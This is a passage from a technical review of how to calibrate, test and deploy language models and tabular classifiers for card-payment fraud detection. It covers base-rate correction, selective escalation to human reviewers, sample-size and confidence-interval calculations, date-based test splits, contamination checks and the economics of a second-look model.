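Multiplying the odds by k adds ln k to the log odds. Platt scaling can fit this shift exactly if its input is the log odds, but not if its input is the raw score s, because the log odds of its output are then linear in s, while the required correction is curved. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling cannot properly calibrate a model that fits an undersampled dataset perfectly.

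Undersampling discards information that no correction can recover. On the dataset with 1.4% positives, Liu's undersampled models were trained on only about 50 records, and their ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did just as badly, which suggests the small training set was the main cause.

### When fraud does not look the same

The odds correction allows the proportion of fraudulent records to differ between the two settings, but it assumes that fraudulent records look the same in both, as do legitimate ones. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that fraudsters' strategies and customers' habits change over time, so payments can easily violate this assumption.

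Suppose criminals start testing stolen cards with $1 online purchases, and this triples the fraud rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The formula would roughly triple the odds of fraud for every payment, including $2,000 in-store purchases that are no riskier than before. The odds for small online purchases, where all the new fraud is, should increase much more.

If an earlier filter stops the obvious frauds, the remaining frauds look more like legitimate payments than those in the calibration data did, so adjusting for a lower base rate is not enough. Calibrating on past alerts is also risky, because the bank selected those payments based on their features, not only on whether they were fraudulent.

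SMOTE also violates the assumption, since its synthetic records change what the rare class looks like. In Liu's tests with one type of boosted-tree model, the odds correction raised average ECE slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu considers the altered rare class a likely explanation but has not proven it. When the assumption is doubtful, the bank needs recent labelled payments from the stream where it will use the model.

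### Estimating an unknown base rate

A bank may not know the current base rate, because customers take weeks to dispute payments. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates it from unlabelled records with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The first estimate is the base rate of the training data. The algorithm corrects every new score using the current estimate, then takes the average corrected score as the next estimate. It repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

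The researchers trained a neural network on balanced artificial data and applied it to test sets with other class shares. The procedure estimated a share of 14.7% when the true share was 10%, and 21.4% when it was 20%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%. These estimates improved classification, but the researchers did not test base rates near 0.1%. If the procedure estimated 1% instead of 0.1%, the balanced-data score of 0.90 would become a fraud probability of 8.3% instead of 0.89%, and the bank would flag the payment.

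An older method that Saerens and colleagues used for comparison starts from the share of records the model flags. With recall r, false positive rate f and flagged share q, the estimate is:

b′ = (q − f) / (r − f)

For payments, a small change in the false positive rate can greatly distort this estimate. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1%, and earlier tests gave a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the false positive rate has since risen to 1.1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.21%. If it has fallen to 0.9%, the formula gives a negative number. EM estimates are also unreliable when the scores are poorly calibrated, so a bank should prefer confirmed fraud counts, even if they are a few months old.

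### Models built to return probabilities

Typed decision models return a probability for each user-defined option instead of writing an answer. The best known is Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares Jev with two open models of the same kind and with ordinary trained classifiers on five public text datasets. The only financial dataset contains sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral, so the study did not test fraud or transactions.

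They simulated prevalence shift by resampling the test data to 50 different class mixes. On the financial sentences, Jev's ECE rose by 1.7 percentage points more than that of DeBERTa, a text classifier they had trained on the task. The difference depended on the mixes and averaged only 0.4 points across 2,000 of them. None of the main tests came close to a shift from 50% fraud to 0.1%.

Jev has no training data for the task and therefore no known base rate to correct from, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. On the financial sentences, Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of about 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. Starting the EM procedure from Jev's own average lowered its ECE under shift by 2.7 points. Starting it from the true class shares made calibration worse for every untrained model on this dataset.

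Labelled examples improved calibration much more than the label-free correction did. On a hate speech dataset, the label-free correction lowered Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.271 to 0.254, while a correction that also used labels lowered it to 0.071. A bank with confirmed fraud cases should therefore use them for calibration before relying on an estimated base rate.

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which would be a problem for payments because a 0.1% chance of fraud and a 0.4% chance would both become 0.00. The odds correction cannot fix this, since zero odds stay at zero. In the five datasets, Jev gave the correct option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases. In repeated calls with the same examples, its choice stayed the same at least 96.4% of the time, but individual probabilities differed by up to 0.29.

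Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, tested Jev on records closer in form to payments. Each of 1,500 emails was a row of fields, such as sender, subject, urgency score and number of spelling errors. Of these emails, 49% were phishing, so always predicting 49% would give a Brier score of 0.250. Jev scored 0.170, a 32% improvement, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.232, only a 7% improvement.

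Jev's ECE was still 0.159, far too high to treat its scores as probabilities. It caught 98% of the phishing emails, and its precision of 71% implies that it flagged 38% of the legitimate ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, those error rates would give a precision of about 0.3%.

### How Laya missed its error target

A bank can let a model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people, which is called selective escalation. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested this with a small open model that answers questions about invoices, customer service, security incidents and the work of AI agents. One such question is whether to release a payment. Nandakishore fixed the plan for the calibration and escalation tests before fitting anything to the test data.

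The cases are synthetic, and the reference answers come from another language model. High accuracy therefore means agreement with that model, which missed a duplicate invoice in one documented case.

As released, Laya was underconfident. Its average confidence was 55.3%, but 76.7% of its answers matched the reference. Nandakishore fitted several corrections to 1,000 decisions from 200 cases and tested them on another 1,000.

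| Correction | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.204 | 0.703 |
| One temperature | 0.037 | 0.536 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.051 | 0.774 |

The plan required choosing the correction with the lowest log loss on the fitting data, which was isotonic regression. On new data, its log loss was worse than with no correction. With so few cases, its step function had fitted chance patterns, and it assigned probabilities close to zero to some answers that turned out to be correct. A sample of 1,000 payments would be far less informative than these 1,000 decisions, because it would contain about one fraud.

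The next step was to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. On the fitting data, a threshold of 70% gave an error rate of 9.2%. On the new data, the model accepted 67% of the decisions, and 14.0% of those were wrong. Nandakishore retrained a second version with a cleaner split of the data. It accepted 58% of the decisions, and 10.3% of those were wrong, still slightly above the 10% limit.

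Nandakishore traced the larger miss to using the same decisions to fit the correction and to choose the threshold. Isotonic regression had lowered the confidence of many wrong answers in that data, so the threshold looked safer than it was. One remedy is to use separate data for the two steps. Another is to choose a threshold at which the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval is below the target. In a later check, the second remedy raised the threshold to 80%, and the error rate on the new data fell to 10.1%, with 53% of decisions accepted.

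Among the accepted answers, 8.6% of those about invoices and 14.7% of those about security incidents were wrong, and one of the wrong security answers had a confidence of 100%. When all five answers about a case had to clear a threshold of 80%, only 11 of 200 cases qualified for automatic handling. Nandakishore concludes that neither this model nor any similar one should be the sole basis for decisions such as releasing a payment.

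### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Another option is to train the model to write better confidence figures. *ConfTuner*, a method from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, uses a version of the Brier score for this. After the model answers a question, the program reads the probability q(i) that it would state each confidence from 0% to 100%. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is:

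loss = sum over i from 0 to 100 of q(i) × (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model would state 90% confidence with probability 0.7 and 20% with probability 0.3. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. If the model always stated 20%, the loss would fall to 0.04. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always states the value closest to its true chance of being right.

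Three small models were trained on questions that require several reasoning steps, then tested on five question-answering datasets, none of them financial. The average expected calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 0.378 to 0.287, and its calibration on school math problems hardly changed.

A bank could adapt the loss by letting y stand for fraud instead of a correct answer, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The bank would also need a finer scale near zero, because even a perfectly trained model would output 0% for every payment with a chance of fraud below 0.5%. This rounding is tolerable for a 2% threshold but makes the output useless for a $5,000 payment, whose threshold is 0.2%.

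### Sending uncertain payments to people

Laya's rule of accepting confident answers does not carry over directly to fraud. It would pass a payment that the model classifies as legitimate with 95% confidence, even though a 5% chance of fraud is enough to justify a review. The bank should therefore route payments by their probability of fraud and set the thresholds according to costs.

The lower limit is 2%. If refusing an honest customer's payment costs $20, refusing without a review costs $20 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than the $10 cost of a review when p is above 50%, so 50% is the upper limit. If the bank freezes the account instead, at a cost of $100 per honest customer, the upper limit rises to 90%. These limits assume that a review does not inconvenience the customer.

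Researchers usually report such a system's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides without a person, and its selective risk, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The table gives an invented result for the running example, with limits of 2% and 50%.

| Route | Payments | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 985,000 | 150 | 984,850 |
| Sent to a person | 14,600 | 490 | 14,110 |
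| Refused automatically | 400 | 360 | 40 |

Coverage is 98.5% and only 0.02% of the automatic decisions are wrong, but 15% of the frauds go through without a review, and one in ten automatic refusals affects an honest customer. A bank should report these last two rates separately, together with coverage, the number of reviews and a confidence interval for each rate. It should calculate them on payments it did not use to fit the correction or choose the limits.

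### Calibration by customer group and amount

A score can be calibrated on average but wrong for every group. Suppose 10,000 payments have a score of 2% and 200 of them are fraudulent, so the score is right overall. If 5,000 are prepaid card payments with 175 frauds and the other 5,000 are debit card payments with 25, the true rates are 3.5% and 0.5%. A bank relying on the score would waste money reviewing the debit payments and treat the prepaid payments, which are clearly worth reviewing, as borderline.

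Differences in base rates can produce gaps like this. The Federal Reserve's fraud rates are 1.116% for prepaid cards and 0.025% for debit payments over the PIN networks. If fraud looked the same on both, a score of 0.90 from data that was half fraud would correspond to a 9.2% chance of fraud for a prepaid payment and 0.22% for a PIN-network payment. A single correction for both would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

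The bank should therefore draw a separate reliability diagram for each main card type, sales channel and customer group. Small groups rarely have enough frauds to fit a separate correction. A reasonable compromise is Platt scaling with the same slope a for all groups and a separate intercept b for each, because the intercept can correct for a difference in base rates and can be estimated from fewer frauds.

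The threshold depends on the size of the payment, so the bank has to check calibration at different scores for different sizes. Good calibration around 2% is little help with $5,000 payments, which need a check close to 0.2%. Even 20,000 payments with scores that low would contain only about 40 frauds.

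## Designing the test

A bank can rely on a measured recall, precision or calibration error only if it tested the model under conditions close to live use. The table lists the steps of such a test in order.

| Step | Reason | Sign that researchers skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision, costs, threshold rule and pass mark | Among many prompts and thresholds, one will look good by luck | The threshold is the one that did best on the test records |
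| Split by date and keep linked accounts together | In live use, later payments and their labels do not exist yet | A random split |
| Wait for labels and audit some passed payments | Fraud reports arrive late or never | No date for when the labels were collected |
| Calculate the sample size | Even a large test may contain few frauds | A recall without the number of frauds |
| Keep every fraud, sample legitimate records and reweight | This saves most of the model calls | Precision at a fraud rate far above the real one |
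| Check for memorised data | The model may have seen public datasets in training | Public data and no check |
| Give competing methods the same information | Otherwise the comparison partly measures access to data | Untuned baselines, or baselines with other fields |
| Repeat runs and vary the prompt | Answers change with chance and wording | One run, one prompt and no count of unreadable answers |

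### Settling the decision first

Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down what happens to a flagged payment, what each outcome costs, how it will set the threshold and what result would be good enough. In the running example, the team could review every payment with at least a 2% chance of being fraudulent, at $10 per review. It could require a net saving of at least $50,000 per million payments compared with the current system, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

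Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on a test set with 13 frauds, and each prompt would catch 80% of frauds in the long run. If their errors are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one prompt catches all 13. Real prompts tend to miss the same frauds, which makes this less likely, but the best-scoring prompt will still usually catch a larger share of frauds in the test than it would in the long run. The team should therefore choose its prompt and threshold on separate validation records and use the test set once.

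*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (Deng, 2026) shows the value of setting a pass mark before a test. The paper proposes a procedure for deciding when a model may approve or block payments without a reviewer. For one test on synthetic bank account applications, Deng stated in advance that the procedure should send every application to a person if the error rate could rise each month by a tenth of its permitted limit. The procedure failed in all ten runs because it still automated about 99% of the decisions, a figure that could have been mistaken for a success without the pass mark.

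### Splitting by date

A random split, like the one in the FinFRE-RAG experiment, lets the search program find labels the bank would not yet have had in live use. The program should use only the labels the bank had when the test payment arrived, so every past record needs both the date of the payment and the date the bank learned the outcome. The same cut-off applies to everything else the team derives from past data, including the choice of fields, the averages used to standardise amounts, the prompt, the threshold and the calibration.

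*Baseline fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, gives a simple example of splitting simulated payments by date. It trains a model on payments from 25–31 July, skips a week to represent the delay before labels arrive, and tests on payments from 8–14 August. The textbook calls a fixed week simplistic, because some customers report fraud quickly while other frauds go unnoticed for months.

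A single test week may be unusual. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* describes prequential validation, which repeats the training and testing with earlier and earlier dates and measures how much the results vary. The same chapter shows why results on the training period are a poor guide to performance on later data. A decision tree 50 levels deep had a perfect average precision (a way of calculating PR-AUC) on its training week but only 0.31 on the test week. A tree six levels deep had 0.66 on the training week and 0.59 on the test week.

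Splitting by date also shows changes in the base rate. Deng divided IEEE-CIS and CCF into three consecutive periods, and the fraud rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | First period | Second period | Test period | Frauds in test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 2.8% (days 0–41) | 4.3% (days 42–69) | 3.7% (days 70–181) | 12,249 |
| CCF | 0.31% (hours 0–11) | 0.14% (hours 12–23) | 0.15% (hours 24–47) | 211 |

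A random split would give all three parts nearly the same fraud rate and hide the problems caused by calibrating a model on one period and using its scores in another. CCF covers only two days, which is too short to measure how a model's performance degrades over weeks or to leave a realistic gap for labels that arrive late.

A split by date can leave linked accounts on both sides of the cut-off. In IEEE-CIS, even a single compromised account can have payments labelled as fraud on both sides. The Handbook's code removes customers from the test week if the bank would already have known they were victims. A stricter test puts all accounts that share a card, device or email address on the same side. The prompt can still include a test customer's earlier payments as unlabelled history, because the bank would have them in live use.

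### Late, missing and wrong labels

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long a real detection system took to block a card after its first fraud. It blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Some cardholders report frauds weeks later. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, banks treat a payment as legitimate once enough time has passed without a dispute.

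Suppose the team in the running example collects its labels when the bank knows about only 800 of the 1,000 frauds. If the other 200 are equally easy to detect, measured recall stays at 80%, but 160 correctly flagged frauds count as false positives, so measured precision falls from 7.4% to 5.9%. If those 200 are harder to detect, measured recall will also be too high. To choose a waiting time, the team can take an older month, plot the share of its frauds known after each week and see where the curve flattens.

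However long the bank waits for labels, it never has them for the current day's payments. Deng proves that past labels alone cannot guarantee today's error rate, because the same past data could occur whether today's automated decisions are all right or all wrong. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast the error rate can change.

Declined payments never get a label, because nobody finds out whether they would have led to a dispute. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system in which security checks and fixed rules reject some payments before the classifier sees them. If the new model will run behind the same rules, the bank can leave these payments out of the test and say so in its results. If the model will replace the rules, a test without these payments omits the cases on which the model and the rules may differ most. The bank could let a small random sample of low-value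 declined payments through and count the losses as a cost of the test.

Investigators' findings are recent and fairly reliable, but they are a biased sample of payments because investigators check the alerts with the highest scores and other recent payments on the same cards. A test set made of these cases is a poor test of whether a new model can find frauds the old model missed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this bias in training data by giving more weight to cases that resembled ordinary payments, but this did not work well.

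Some frauds are never recorded as fraud because neither the old system nor the customer noticed them. A random audit can estimate how many there are, but it is expensive. In the running example, the classifier with 80% recall passes 989,210 payments, 200 of them fraudulent. Auditing 10,000 of these at random would cost $100,000 and find about two frauds. The auditors would also have to contact the customers, because the payment record gives them no better evidence than the model had.

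The bank will find more frauds if it audits suspicious payments at a higher rate than others. It could check one in ten of the 20,000 payments just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, for about 3,000 audits in total. It would then count each fraud it finds in the first group as ten and each fraud in the second as 1,000. The estimate is correct on average, but a single fraud found in the second group would add 1,000 to the total, so the estimate for low-scoring payments remains very uncertain.

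### How many frauds the test needs

The number of records needed to measure a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For recall, n counts only frauds. For the false positive rate, it counts only legitimate records.

| Aim | Records of that class | Total payments at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 80%, within 10 points | 62 frauds | 62,000 |
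| Recall of 80%, within 5 points | 246 frauds | 246,000 |
| Recall of 80%, within 2 points | 1,537 frauds | 1.5 million |
| False positive rate of 1%, within 0.1 points | 38,000 legitimate | 38,000 |
| False positive rate of 0.1%, within 0.02 points | 96,000 legitimate | 96,000 |
| False positive rate of 0.01%, within 0.002 points | 960,000 legitimate | 960,000 |

In the PaySim test by Tan and colleagues, every language model with retrieved examples caught 11 of the 13 frauds, or 85%. The simple formula would give a margin of 20 points and an upper limit above 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

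[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 11 of 13 frauds caught, this gives a recall between 58% and 96%. The bank in the running example would miss 420 frauds per million payments at 58% recall and 40 at 96%.

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. The random forest caught all 13 frauds, two more than the language models. Only the cases on which two models disagree help to tell them apart, so McNemar's test uses only those. The random forest and a language model disagree on just two frauds. If they were equally good at finding fraud, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

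The sample-size formula also assumes that the frauds are independent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found more fraudulent payments than fraudulent cards in their data, since thieves often use a card several times. If each stolen card had three fraudulent payments and the model caught either all three or none, 246 frauds would provide only as much information as 82 independent ones. The margin of error for a recall of 80% would then be about 9 percentage points instead of 5.

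The team should report results by card as well as by payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend card precision, the share of cards checked each day that turn out to be compromised. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 compromised ones, card precision is 40%. Only 50 cards were compromised that day, so the highest possible value was 50%. The researchers therefore also divide card precision by this maximum, which gives 80%.

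Showing that a model makes almost no errors requires a different calculation. Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of automatically approved payments are fraudulent. If an audit finds no fraud at all, the required number of audited payments is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001), or about 2,995

In the running example, about 0.02% of the passed payments are fraudulent, well under the limit. But an audit of this size would still have a 45% chance of finding at least one fraud, in which case the bank would need a larger sample. The required sample also grows with the number of thresholds the bank considers. If the bank wants to choose freely among 40 thresholds and divides the 5% risk of error equally among them, it needs about 6,700 audited payments without a fraud. It can avoid this increase by fixing the threshold beforehand.

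### Sampling the legitimate payments

At the speed Tan and colleagues measured with retrieved examples, GPT-OSS-20B would need almost six days to judge 246,000 payments one after another. Nearly all of that time would go on legitimate payments. The team can keep every fraud and take a random sample of the legitimate payments, as long as it gives each sampled payment the right weight:

w = legitimate payments in the test period / legitimate payments in the sample

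precision = TP / (TP + w × FP)

Suppose the team keeps all 1,000 frauds in the running example and samples 100,000 of the 999,000 legitimate payments, so w is 9.99. The model flags 800 of the frauds and 1,000 of the sampled legitimate payments. Those 1,000 represent 9,990 false positives in the full data, so precision is 800 / 10,790, or 7.4%. Without the weight, precision would appear to be 44%. Sampling avoids about 90% of the model calls and still estimates the false positive rate to within 0.06 percentage points.

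Precision, MCC, PR-AUC, the Brier score, reliability diagrams and costs all need these weights. Recall, the false positive rate and ROC-AUC do not.

The team should sample only the payments that the model will classify and leave the pool of past cases complete. If it removed nine-tenths of the legitimate payments from the pool, a group of similar payments that was 10% fraudulent would become about 53% fraudulent. A model that relies on the share of frauds among its examples would then flag far too many payments as fraudulent.

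### Has the model seen the data before?

A language model's training text may include public datasets and their labels. CCF is an obvious candidate, since it was the second most upvoted of 434,571 datasets on Kaggle when Allen checked in February 2025.

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) introduces four tests of whether a model has memorised a table. In the first three, the model has to continue the file from its opening rows, continue it from a random row, or fill in one highly distinctive value. The fourth checks only whether the model gets the first token of the next row right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised at least the opening rows of all six popular datasets tested, and GPT-4 could reproduce two of them in full.

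The researchers then made small changes to the numbers and format that should not have affected classification. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets but did not fall on new ones. A bank can run the same comparison on any dataset if it changes amounts by a few cents and rewords the field names without altering their meaning.

Bordt and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ index. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, a year covered by its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022. Testing a model on financial data from years covered by its training data can therefore make it look accurate even if it has no forecasting skill.

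Passing these tests does not prove that a dataset is new to the model. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, applied them to six open-weight models and found no sign that any had memorised Adult, a census dataset that has been public since 1996. They proposed multiple-choice questions instead, in which the model must either pick the right values for hidden fields or tell the real row from four with altered values. They found signs of contamination in four of eight datasets.

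Silvestri and colleagues use a deliberately lenient criterion, counting a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing. General knowledge could be enough for that, since a model that knows doctors usually have degrees can reject an altered row without having seen the real one. They therefore also compare the models with simple statistical guesses based on the data, and treat beating these as stronger evidence of contamination.

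Another probe removes all examples of one class from the prompt and then has the model classify records of that class. A model that learns only from the prompt cannot recover the missing label. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model still recovered the hidden labels of two well-known datasets almost perfectly. The result is harder to interpret for fraud. A model shown only legitimate payments could correctly label an unusual one as fraudulent because it differs from the examples, without having memorized the dataset.

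*The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, presents each example in 35 prompt formats to limit the benefit of memorization, which is assumed to depend on exact wording. A model that recalled the answer in only one format would score 2.8% on that example. The paper acknowledges that some contamination could remain.

These checks are rare. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers on language models for tables and found that none had checked for contamination. On CCF, no model in Tan and colleagues' direct-prompting test had an MCC above 0.07. A model that had memorized the labels should have done much better, so this is some indirect evidence against contamination. The safest test data are the bank's own unpublished payments, made after the model's training data ends.

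### What simulated payments can show

Simulated data avoid the problems of missing labels and privacy. The simulator records which payments are fraudulent and can produce as many of them as the test requires. A bank can use such data to check that its program reads every answer, that its weights give the right precision and that its calibration method still works when the base rate changes suddenly.

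Simulated data cannot show how much real fraud the model would catch. In the simulator used by the Fraud Detection Handbook, one rule labels every payment above 220 as fraud. A small decision tree trained on the data put its cut-off at 218.67, nearly matching the rule. A language model that found the same rule would score well but might have learned nothing about how real criminals behave.

Allen's CardSim replaces fixed rules of this kind with published statistics on how fraudulent payments differ from legitimate ones, but it is still limited to the patterns in those statistics. Its shops have no characteristics except their location, and its customers' behaviour does not change over time. Results on simulated data are most useful for finding faults in the test before the team uses real labels.

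### Fair opponents

The baselines should include the bank's current system and a well-tuned tabular model. Tuning also requires enough frauds in the validation data. Tan and colleagues tried 50 settings for each tabular model and kept the one with the best MCC on 2,000 validation records. At the original fraud rates, those records contain only about three frauds in each of the CCF and PaySim datasets. Chance must have strongly affected which setting scored best, and better tuning might have widened the tabular models' lead.

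A weak baseline can make almost any new method look good. When Deng replaced XGBoost with logistic regression, the share of IEEE-CIS payments the procedure could approve automatically fell from 84% to 36%. The team should put similar effort into tuning the language model and the baselines, and report how many prompts and settings it tried for each.

The team needs two versions of the tabular model to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the information it receives. The first version should receive exactly the fields in the prompt, including any summary of the customer's history, and the second should receive all the bank's data. If the language model beats the first but loses to the second, it uses limited information well, but the bank would still do better with the tabular model.

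If the prompt contains retrieved examples, the baselines should also include the nearest-neighbour vote.

### Repeated and reworded questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same payment can receive different scores in different runs. Tan and colleagues averaged three runs with a moderate amount of randomness, but they did not report how much the runs differed. An average can also hide changes to individual decisions. Suppose two runs each flag 1% of the legitimate payments in the running example, but only half of the payments flagged in one run are also flagged in the other. Each run has 9,990 false positives, but 14,985 legitimate payments are flagged at least once.

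Field order and wording can still affect the model's decisions when randomness is turned off, and AlMarri and colleagues recommend varying the punctuation between fields too. A practical test could combine five field orders with three wordings, giving 15 prompts per payment. It should include all the frauds and many legitimate payments with scores close to the threshold, since those decisions are the most likely to change. The team should report the share of decisions that changed and the highest and lowest recall and false positive rate across the 15 prompts.

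The results have to include answers that the program cannot read. Suppose the model gives readable answers for 900 of 1,000 frauds and flags 720 of them. Its recall is 80% if the team drops the unreadable answers, but 72% if the bank lets those payments through. The team should count unreadable answers separately for frauds and legitimate payments, because even if they are rare overall, they could be costly if they mostly occur on frauds.

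### What to report

Counting frauds can give a misleading picture of the money saved. Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), researchers at JP Morgan, describe value detection rate as a well-known industry measure that takes account of the savings from prevented fraud. A simple version is recall by value:

recall by value = money in the frauds the model caught / money in all frauds

Suppose the 800 frauds the model catches in the running example average $400 and the 200 it misses average $900. Recall is then 80% by count but only 64% by value. In Deng's experiment on CCF, fraud's share of the automatically approved payments was about three times as large by value as by count.

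Recall by value can depend heavily on a few large frauds, so it needs its own confidence interval. The team can draw cards at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many cards as the test set, and then recalculate recall by value. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 such samples is the interval. Drawing whole cards rather than single transactions also accounts for cards with several frauds.

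The table shows a report for the running example, with 100,000 sampled legitimate payments and invented figures for amounts, calibration and repeatability. Precision is for flagged payments only, not an average over both classes. The cost includes reviews and missed fraud but not running the model. The report should give the same rows for every baseline, along with the test dates, the date of the labels and the exact model version.

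| Result | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 800 of 1,000 | – |
| Sampled legitimate payments flagged | 1,000 of 100,000 (weight 9.99) | – |
| Recall | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.94% to 1.06% |
| Precision at a 0.1% base rate | 7.4% | 7.0% to 7.9% |
| Recall by value | 64% | from resampled cards |
| Frauds among payments scored 1% to 3% | 60 expected, 48 found | 35 to 64 |
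| Cost per 1,000 payments | $288, against $500 with no flags | from resampled cards |
| Unreadable answers | 3 frauds, 250 sampled legitimate payments | – |
| Flags that changed when the prompt changed | 6% | from resampled cards |

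## From the test to live use

A model that passes an offline test still has to return results in time, at a tolerable cost, and in a form that staff can use. Published research contains little evidence on any of this. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 works on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related security problems. Gabani found that none of the 18 works on fraud or investigation reported the time per decision, the dollar cost per decision or the calibration of the scores. One gave the running time of a batch, one counted tokens, and three had some evidence from investigations or users.

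The zero for time is debatable, because Tan and colleagues' FinFRE-RAG paper, one of the 18, did report seconds per payment. Gabani also worked alone, so nobody else checked how the sources were classified. Gabani searched specifically for production systems in moderation, but not for cost and speed in fraud. The survey covers few studies of card fraud at banks, and its counts stop in May 2026. Still, most of the fraud experiments described so far measured only how well a model classified stored records, which fits the survey's main finding.

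Gabani proposes a minimum checklist for anyone who wants to put a language model into live use.

| Evidence | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Latency budget | How fast must the whole process be, and what share of cases goes to the language model? |
| Cost per decision | What does each call cost at the expected volume, and is the improvement worth it? |
| Decision threshold | Which scores trigger an automatic action, a human review or nothing? |
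| Explanation integrity | Does evidence support the stated reasons, and would tests expose invented ones? |
| Adversarial pressure | What happens when somebody plants misleading text in a record or among the retrieved cases? |

Calibration should be reported with the threshold, and Gabani proposes reporting the effects on reviewers and customers separately. Few systems come close to this standard. The FAA Framework, which investigates credit card fraud in several steps, is one of the best documented in the survey, with 500 test investigations. Its evaluation covers the relevance of the evidence and the logic of the conclusions, but not speed, dollar cost, calibration, thresholds or attacks.

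### Four places for a language model

The amount of this evidence a bank needs depends on where it puts the model. The table uses the running example and a first model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The times are approximate.

| Placement | Cases per million payments | Time allowed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every payment | 1,000,000 | about a second for a card payment | can flag or refuse |
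| Second look at a faster model's flags | 10,890 | seconds to minutes, if the bank can hold the payment | can clear or reorder flags |
| Support for an investigator | as many as the team reviews | minutes | none, since a person decides |
| Offline work | none | hours or days | none over single payments |

If the million payments arrive in one day, the bank receives about 12 per second. GPT-OSS-20B took about 2 seconds per payment when given retrieved examples, so the bank would have to process 23 payments at once on average, and more at busy times. If the bank used the model only for a second look, the model would receive just one payment every 8 seconds.

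In offline work, the language model prepares something that a faster system uses later. Two examples are SAGE, which writes the code for an ordinary classifier, and FLAG, a system in Gabani's survey in which a language model enriches account descriptions and a separate model scores the links between accounts.

Gabani concludes that the most defensible arrangement for now is to use a fast conventional model for routine decisions and a language model for explanations, hard cases and investigations. The accuracy results support this for banks with plenty of labeled data, because tabular models usually outperformed prompted language models on the same records.

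### The economics of a second look

The base rate is 8.3% among the first model's 10,890 flags, compared with 0.1% overall, so even a language model with mediocre error rates can be useful there.

If the model correctly clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of the frauds, it removes 8,082 payments from the review queue and saves $80,820. It also lets 90 frauds through, which costs $45,000, so the bank gains $35,820 before the cost of running the model. If the model wrongly clears 20% of the frauds, the savings are $81,720 and the extra losses are $90,000, so the bank would do better without it. Clearing payments is worthwhile only if less than 2% of the cleared group is fraudulent, the same threshold as for flagging a payment.

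The 100 frauds that the first model missed never reach the language model. If each stage catches 90% of the frauds it receives, the two together catch 81% of all frauds. The bank can recover some of the missed frauds only by loosening the first filter. If the first model flagged 96% of the frauds and 5% of the legitimate payments, the language model would receive 50,910 payments, nearly five times as many as before, and their base rate would be 1.9%.

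A more cautious bank could use the language model to reorder the queue without removing any flags. This helps when the team cannot review every flag, and a wrong score delays a review instead of cancelling it. Whether the model removes flags or only reorders them, the bank has to calibrate the scores on flagged payments rather than ordinary ones.

### Speed and running cost

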